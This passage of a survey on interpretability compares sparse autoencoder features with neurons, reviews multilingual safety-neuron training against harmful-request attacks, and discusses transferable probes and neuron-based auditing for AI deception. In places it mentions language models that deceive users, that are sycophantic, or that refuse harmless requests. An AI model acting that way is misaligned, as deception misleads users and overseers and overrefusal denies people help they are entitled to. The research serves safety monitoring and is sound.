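A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate meanings that share neurons. If one neuron responds to both French and lists, its activation alone isn't enough to distinguish them. But other neurons in the layer will usually differ between the two cases, so the SAE can learn a separate direction for each combination of activations.

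### Applying the entropy score to features

Andrylie and colleagues' method, SAE-LAPE, measures how often each feature is active in each language and computes the same entropy as LAPE. LAPE's activity threshold suits neurons, which are often active on half of all tokens, but few SAE features are active nearly that often. SAE-LAPE therefore requires a feature to be active, in at least one language, on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the example texts.

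They then assign each feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least half its highest value across languages, and keep the features assigned to only one language. A feature that is active on 40 per cent of Thai tokens counts as Thai if it's active on less than 20 per cent of tokens in every other language.

That rule is fairly loose. A feature active on 40 per cent of Thai tokens and 19 per cent of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would pass, although its entropy is 2.68 nats, close to the maximum of 2.71 for 15 languages. The method section sets no limit on entropy, so it's worth checking a selected feature's entropy before calling it specific.

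The search found 540 features specific to a single language among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Most are in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages are distributed similarly, but those shared by nine or more are mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits the shared representation that Tang's team proposed.

To find out what the features mean, the team had one language model describe each feature from examples and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. Median accuracy was about 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing. That accuracy is typical of SAE features.

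### What features isolate that neurons don't

Some features respond to something narrower than a whole language. In the last layer, one English feature responds to conversation and storytelling, and another to formal or factual writing. Several Korean features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature responds to the word "Thailand".

The label "Thailand" can't fully describe the feature, though. To be selected, the feature had to be active in at least 98 per cent of the examples in a language, and few Thai sentences mention the country. The label probably describes only the feature's strongest activations, a problem that also arises when neurons are interpreted from their top examples. Some features also aren't monosemantic. One selected as Turkish also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and one selected as Japanese is strongly active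 on parts of Bulgarian words.

Andrylie and colleagues compared features with LAPE neurons by changing the feed-forward layer's output at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, z^{\max}_j\, \mathbf{d}^{\,j}$$

where $\mathbf{d}^{\,j}$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z^{\max}_j$ its highest activation in the sample and $\alpha$ a scaling factor. With $\alpha = -0.2$, perplexity rose mainly in the target language and little in the others. The same procedure with neurons had weaker and less specific effects. English was an exception, perhaps because the SAE splits English into many narrow features that are too rare to be selected.

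The method subtracts a fixed amount of a feature's direction from every token, which isn't the same as switching the feature off. If the feature's maximum is 10, the method subtracts twice its direction, even from tokens where the feature was at zero. Part of the damage may come from pushing the model into unusual states, as when researchers set a gated neuron to −1.

In the second comparison, the team identified a text's language by counting how many features for each language were active and choosing the language with the highest count. In Llama 3.2 1B, this was almost as accurate as fastText, a standard language-identification program, but counting neurons instead worked badly. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, both methods were broadly comparable to fastText, with weaknesses in some languages.

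The failure in Llama may therefore be due more to the counting method than to the neurons. LAPE's sets of neurons differ greatly in size between languages. Suppose one language has 1,000 neurons that are each active on 5 per cent of foreign tokens. They add an average of 50 to the count per token. A second language with 60 neurons, each active on 60 per cent of its own tokens, adds only 36, so the first language gets the higher count even on text in the second. Andrylie's team acknowledge that their method favours languages with more features. Dividing each language's count by its average on mixed text would be easy and might greatly improve the neurons' results.

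Steering with sparse features has much the same problem as steering with neurons. Andrylie and colleagues amplified each language's features in Llama and had the model generate 100 texts per language without a prompt. Increasing the steering strength $\alpha$ made the target language more common but also produced more incoherent text. In some runs, the model wrote program code in English with comments in the target language, so the features can change the language of the prose without breaking the code.

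### Whether features recur across models

The language features of Gemma 2 have a similar layer profile to those of Llama 3.2. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between neurons' layer profiles, because the team didn't match individual features. Also, EleutherAI trained the Llama SAEs on multilingual text, whereas Google trained the Gemma SAEs mainly on English. A Thai feature could therefore be missing from Gemma's SAE even if Gemma represents Thai in the same way as Llama.

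Work on superposition provides better evidence. Longon's toy networks often shared features that comparing their individual neurons didn't reveal, and Liu and colleagues found that SAE features match better across real models than raw activations do. Neither result concerns language features specifically. Other researchers have trained one SAE on several models, using a small set of vision models. A joint SAE is designed to find shared features, so it's less suited to measuring how much the models differ.

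The matching test for language neurons would also work for sparse features. If Thai features matched across models within Thai text but Thai neurons didn't, that would be strong evidence that the models learn the same things about Thai but store them differently.

### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Many papers on circuits compared SAE features with the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which is a weak baseline because those coordinates aren't a privileged basis. In the subject–verb test, the neurons inside the layer performed much closer to SAE features than the output coordinates did.

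The rest of the gap came from the method for ranking units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates each unit's contribution by averaging gradients over a series of intermediate activations. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates are noisy. Arora's team used another method, RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number for the given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, neurons and SAE features reached the same performance with sets of about the same size. Results were similar in Gemma 2.

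They judged each set by whether the model's preference for the correct verb stayed as strong when everything outside the set was held at its average activation, and vanished when the set itself was. The set of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier nearly met both criteria. The SAE sets could also include an error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so an explanation that needs this term depends on something the features don't describe.

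A small set of neurons can still be hard to understand. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons. Arora's team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. The most useful single neuron, in layer 23, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions.

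Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons whose contribution to the answer separated one language from the other eight. These neurons were spread through the network, with a large peak in the final layers, but they found none that controlled the output language by itself.

Some of those hundreds of neurons probably aren't language neurons in any useful sense. One neuron that separates English perfectly has the description "tokens corresponding to 'Answer'", and the English prompts all contain that word. With only six similar prompts per language, a neuron that responds to a word in the template looks the same as one that responds to the language. Still, no single neuron or sparse feature has so far been found to control the choice of language. This agrees with the steering experiments,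 which change hundreds of neurons or many features at once.

### Object dimensions in 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models using similarities between images rather than neurons or SAE features. For each model, they measured how similarly the next-to-last layer represents every pair of images in a set of 22,248 photographs of objects. Rotating a layer's activations leaves these similarities unchanged, so the method can find agreement between models whose neurons don't match at all.

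They then approximated each model's table of similarities, $S$, with 50 dimensions:

$$S \approx WW^{\top}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, and every image has a loading of zero or more on it. If a cat has a loading of 0.8 on an animal dimension and a dog has 0.7, the dimension adds 0.56 to their similarity. If a spoon has a loading of zero, the dimension adds nothing to its similarity with either animal.

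The team measured how far a dimension recurs by pairing the dimensions of every two models one to one, then averaging the squared cosine between each dimension and its partners in all the other models. They corrected the score for chance by shuffling the images, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even the highest score is well below the practical maximum of about 0.84, which is the agreement between separate runs of the method on a single model.

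The controls (random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks) scored near the bottom, so the photographs and architectures do not produce the agreement without training. Similarly, untrained networks have few Rosetta Neurons.

Dimensions that recurred were also easier to interpret. Human raters looked at the 64 images with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 dimensions and found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal. Most universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food. As with neurons, this test uses only the top examples, but the full loadings also suggest grouping by meaning. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78 per cent of the variance lay between object categories instead of within them.

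Model size had almost no relation to universality. This doesn't contradict the power law for Rosetta Neurons, because every model had 50 dimensions, however many neurons it contained. Universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's similarity table than other dimensions did, whereas removing Rosetta Neurons from Pythia did more damage than removing other neurons. The two tests measure different things, since a dimension can account for a lot of similarity without affecting what the model does.

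### What each unit costs and misses

Studying neurons requires no extra training, and researchers can switch them on and off directly. But a search for single neurons will miss a feature spread over many of them, and matching will count that feature as missing from both models.

SAE features can recover some of these, but they require a lot of computation. For Llama 3.2 1B, the encoders and decoders for all 16 layers contain about 8.6 billion weights, roughly seven times as many as the model itself. Each new model needs new SAEs, and following a model through its training would take still more computation. Arora and colleagues point out that features can also split, when one concept breaks up into several narrower ones, or absorb one another, when a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. SAEs trained on two models could therefore produce different features even where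 the models share the same ones.

The most demanding step in finding the object dimensions is building a table of about 495 million similarities per model. Mahner's team acknowledge that the method can't recover features in superposition or concepts at several levels of abstraction. Each dimension is a list of loadings on a fixed set of images, so researchers can't ablate it directly in the network. To test whether a model uses its animal dimension, they would first have to locate the neurons or directions that produce it.

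## What these neurons contribute to alignment

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but they do most of this training in English, and it gives less protection to people who use other languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages with their answers to the same requests in English. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how safely it handled the request. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 in English and 32.2 in the African languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 and 96.7.

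In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they tested 13 models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 17.4 percentage points more often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in languages with more training text. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was close to zero. The neuron studies below use open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters, so their methods may be less useful for the leading models.

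Safety is also harder to measure in these languages. Azime's team found that models often failed to help with a harmful request because their answers were garbled. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will therefore overstate how safe the model is.

### Safety neurons shared with English

In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose that refusals in other languages depend on units that also support refusals in English. They studied Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. Each "neuron" in their study is a row or column of a weight matrix in an attention layer, not a feed-forward neuron.

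For each language, the team collected 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. They scored each unit by how far the model's output vector moves, on average, when the unit is switched off. In every layer they listed the top 3 per cent of units for harmful requests and the top 3 per cent for ordinary ones. The safety neurons for language $\ell$ are those on the first list but not the second, and the shared safety neurons are those that English has too:

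$$\mathrm{MS}_\ell = S_\ell(\text{harmful}) \setminus S_\ell(\text{ordinary}), \qquad \mathrm{SS}_\ell = \mathrm{MS}_\ell \cap \mathrm{MS}_{\text{English}}$$

Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, so each list has 300. If 276 units are on both Thai lists, Thai has 24 safety neurons in that layer. If ten of those are also English safety neurons, those ten are shared. To test whether the selected units affect refusals, the team suppressed them, and refusals weakened far more than when they suppressed random units.

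To strengthen the shared set, they translated the 802 harmful requests and refusals into the other languages and trained the model on all the versions, updating only the English safety neurons. Every shared set is part of the English set, so they hoped the model would learn to use more of the units that already support refusals in English when it responds to Bengali requests.

The table shows the attack success rate on MultiJail, the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over the seven languages.

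| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| English safety neurons | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Random neurons | 5.1 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| English examples only | 23.5 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| All parameters | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

Training the selected neurons worked best in all three models. But in Gemma and Llama, training the same number of random neurons achieved more than 60 per cent of the improvement, so the translated examples accounted for much of the benefit. In Qwen, the choice of neurons accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

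The improvement also extended to languages left out of the training. When the team trained Llama without Bengali, its attack success rate in Bengali fell from 66 to 13 per cent on one benchmark and from 73 to 15 per cent on another.

General ability hardly changed. Gemma's and Qwen's scores on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, and MMLU, a test of knowledge, changed by −0.9 to +1.3 points. Training all the parameters lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 79.0 to 12.9. Guessing would score about 25, so that run probably went wrong and makes a poor comparison. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. It gives a few examples of sensible answers, but a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

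### Too few safety neurons, or too weak a signal

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to a shortage of safety neurons, and report that languages with more of them have lower attack success rates. But their overlap figures are evidence against a shortage. On average, 94.7 per cent of the English units for ordinary requests are also on the list for harmful ones, compared with 91.0 per cent in Bengali. If both lists are the same size, as the 3 per cent rule implies, removing the shared units from the harmful-request list leaves more safety neurons in Bengali than in English.

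The size of the trained set is puzzling too. The team report updating 0.51 per cent of Llama's parameters. Attention matrices hold about a sixth of the model's parameters, so 3 per cent of the attention parameters is about 0.5 per cent of the model. The training may therefore have covered the whole top 3 per cent, including the many units that matter just as much for ordinary requests.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a different explanation. They tested three open models, which refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer. In the high-resource languages, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The difference is a "harmfulness direction", and a request's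 score is how far its activations point that way.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, but the harmful ones scored lower than in English. A hypothetical model might refuse any request that scores above 5. Harmful requests might average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 2 in English and 0 in Swahili. The scores would separate the two kinds in both languages, but the model would still answer most of the harmful requests in Swahili.

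Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. While the model ran, they added the direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points without changing the model's weights.

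Both explanations could be partly right, since the shared units might help the model refuse once it has recognised harm. But Aziz's account better explains the results for random neurons. If the model already recognises harm and only needs to become more likely to refuse, training many different sets of parameters could have that effect.

### Safety neurons shared between images and text

In July 2026, Shi, Shen and colleagues extended the idea to vision-language versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen in *One Anchor for All*, this time studying feed-forward neurons. They used three kinds of input in each language: a harmful image with harmless text, a harmless image with harmful text, and a harmless pair. They scored each neuron by multiplying its average activation by the length of its output weights, much as Zhao and colleagues had done for language neurons, and kept the top 10 per cent in each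 layer.

Subtracting the neurons for harmless pairs leaves an image-risk set $\mathrm{IS}_\ell$ and a text-risk set $\mathrm{TS}_\ell$ for each language. The final set contains the neurons that are in both sets for English and in both for at least one other language:

$$\mathrm{MLS} = \bigcup_{\ell \neq \text{English}} \big(\mathrm{IS}_\ell \cap \mathrm{TS}_\ell \cap \mathrm{IS}_{\text{English}} \cap \mathrm{TS}_{\text{English}}\big)$$

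A neuron that meets these conditions in English and French therefore qualifies even if it has no role in processing Japanese. The team searched for these neurons in six languages and kept Arabic, Norwegian, Finnish and Russian for testing. They then trained only the selected neurons, about 0.03 per cent of the parameters, on English examples alone. The table gives attack success rates across all ten languages, first for harmful images and then for harmful text.

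| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 / 29.3 | 23.6 / 16.2 | 30.7 / 19.6 |
| Shared safety neurons | 4.9 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 10.0 / 6.9 |
| Random neurons | 17.7 / 14.5 | 12.4 / 9.0 | 19.3 / 12.4 |
| All parameters | 8.1 / 6.9 | 13.5 / 7.1 | 17.7 / 9.3 |

The selected neurons again did best, but random neurons from the same layers achieved 49 to 63 per cent of the improvement. English examples can evidently improve refusals in other languages even when the trained neurons have no special connection to safety. In Zhang's experiments, English examples alone had made Gemma 2 less safe, so how well they transfer must depend on the model or the details of training.

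None of the ten languages is as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Khmer, so this is a mild test of the original problem. Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen on Bengali requests from MultiJail, but attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time before training, which left almost no room for improvement. In Javanese, the success rate fell from 5.7 to 4.8 per cent after training.

Unlike Zhang's team, they counted refusals of harmless requests. Of 218 such requests, Gemma refused 4 before training and 20 afterwards, while Qwen refused 15 before and 14 afterwards. Gemma refused 19 when all its parameters were trained, so the method made it about as cautious as ordinary training did, but part of its gain in safety came with a loss of usefulness. Scores on mathematics and on questions about images either rose or fell by less than one point.

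### Reusing an interpretation in another model

The neurons that Zhang and Shi describe are shared between languages or kinds of input within one model. Neurons shared between models might let researchers apply a description of one model's neuron to its counterpart in another, which is the broader reuse that Olah's team had in mind with their "periodic table".

The matching experiments support part of this idea, and the JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues found also worked on a collection that wasn't used to select it. But a description fits its own neuron imperfectly, and matching that neuron to a counterpart in another model adds more error. Suppose a description's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the neuron it describes, and that neuron correlates at 0.7 with its counterpart. If the errors are unrelated, the predictions will correlate at only 0.42 with the counterpart, and related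 errors could lower this to −0.15. A copied description therefore still needs to be tested in the new model.

The evidence is more direct for reusing probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. They ran the same 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and fitted a rotation that lines up the two models' activations. Applying this rotation to a probe from the first model gives a probe for the second without needing any labelled examples from it.

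The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For properties of the request, such as whether it is harmful, the best simple probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of their advantage over guessing.

Probes for sycophancy, which predict whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user, did worse. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the same kind of probe, and from 0.82 to 0.62 for a more flexible kind. This is partly because the models were sycophantic on different requests, so the correct labels differed between models.

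Results with another method also depend on the task. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by its distance from several hundred fixed examples, which gives every model the same set of coordinates. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, although a probe trained on the target model could still identify the correct answer well.

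A close match between activations doesn't guarantee that a transfer will work. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps fitted the sample sentences better than a rotation did but transferred probes less well. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a failed attempt to pass information between two models by translating activations, even though the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real activations. Neuron matching may have the same problem, because its main evidence that two neurons correspond is a high correlation.

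Directions that change a model's output also transfer unevenly between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that switch the language of a model's answer and transferred them between two sizes of Gemma 2. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A successful transfer shows what the direction does in the target model, but not that both models represent the concept identically, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out.

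### From matched responses to deception

All these transfers use whole activation vectors, so they don't show that single neurons can be reused in the same way. The matching experiments used base models, so they don't show whether the same neurons would track deception, or another safety-relevant trait, in an assistant. Le and Li's test on a chat model gives some reason for caution, since only one of their three sets of language neurons clearly kept its effect.

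Deception is also a harder case than JavaScript because a neuron that responds to descriptions of lies may not become active when its own model is deceiving a user. If the text used for matching describes someone lying, two neurons may match only because both respond to such descriptions. The probe results suggest that the difference between what a model reads and what it does matters, because properties of the request transferred better than sycophancy, which is the model's own behavior.

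A fair test would need two assistants that sometimes deceive, with reliable labels for when each does so. Researchers would choose a neuron in the first assistant, use ordinary text to find its counterpart in the second, and then check whether the counterpart predicts when the second assistant deceives. They would also need to compare the counterpart with a transferred probe, which can use the whole layer.

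### Behaviour spread over many neurons

A more basic objection is that a dangerous behaviour may have no neuron of its own. This concern grows with model size, because under Dravid's power law shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of larger models. Armstrong and colleagues found no dedicated neurons for the academic subjects they studied. If deception is similar, examining one neuron at a time will miss it, though sparse features might recover some of what single neurons miss.

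Because of this objection, neurons can't be used to certify that a model is safe, but even an incomplete map of them can help auditors decide where to look. Suppose 20 of 10,000 conversations contain deception, and a neuron flags 58 conversations, including 8 of the 20. An auditor who reads those 58 finds eight cases, while one who reads 58 at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any. The neuron still misses 12 cases, so the lack of a flag is very little evidence that a conversation is free of deception.

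A probe will often be the better tool for a behaviour that people already know how to label. Developers use probes to catch misuse of deployed models, as Bakker and Louizos note. Neurons have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A probe can find only what its training examples define, but an auditor who reads descriptions of a model's neurons may find something that no one had thought to test. The auditor would then need an intervention to test whether the model's behaviour depends on it.
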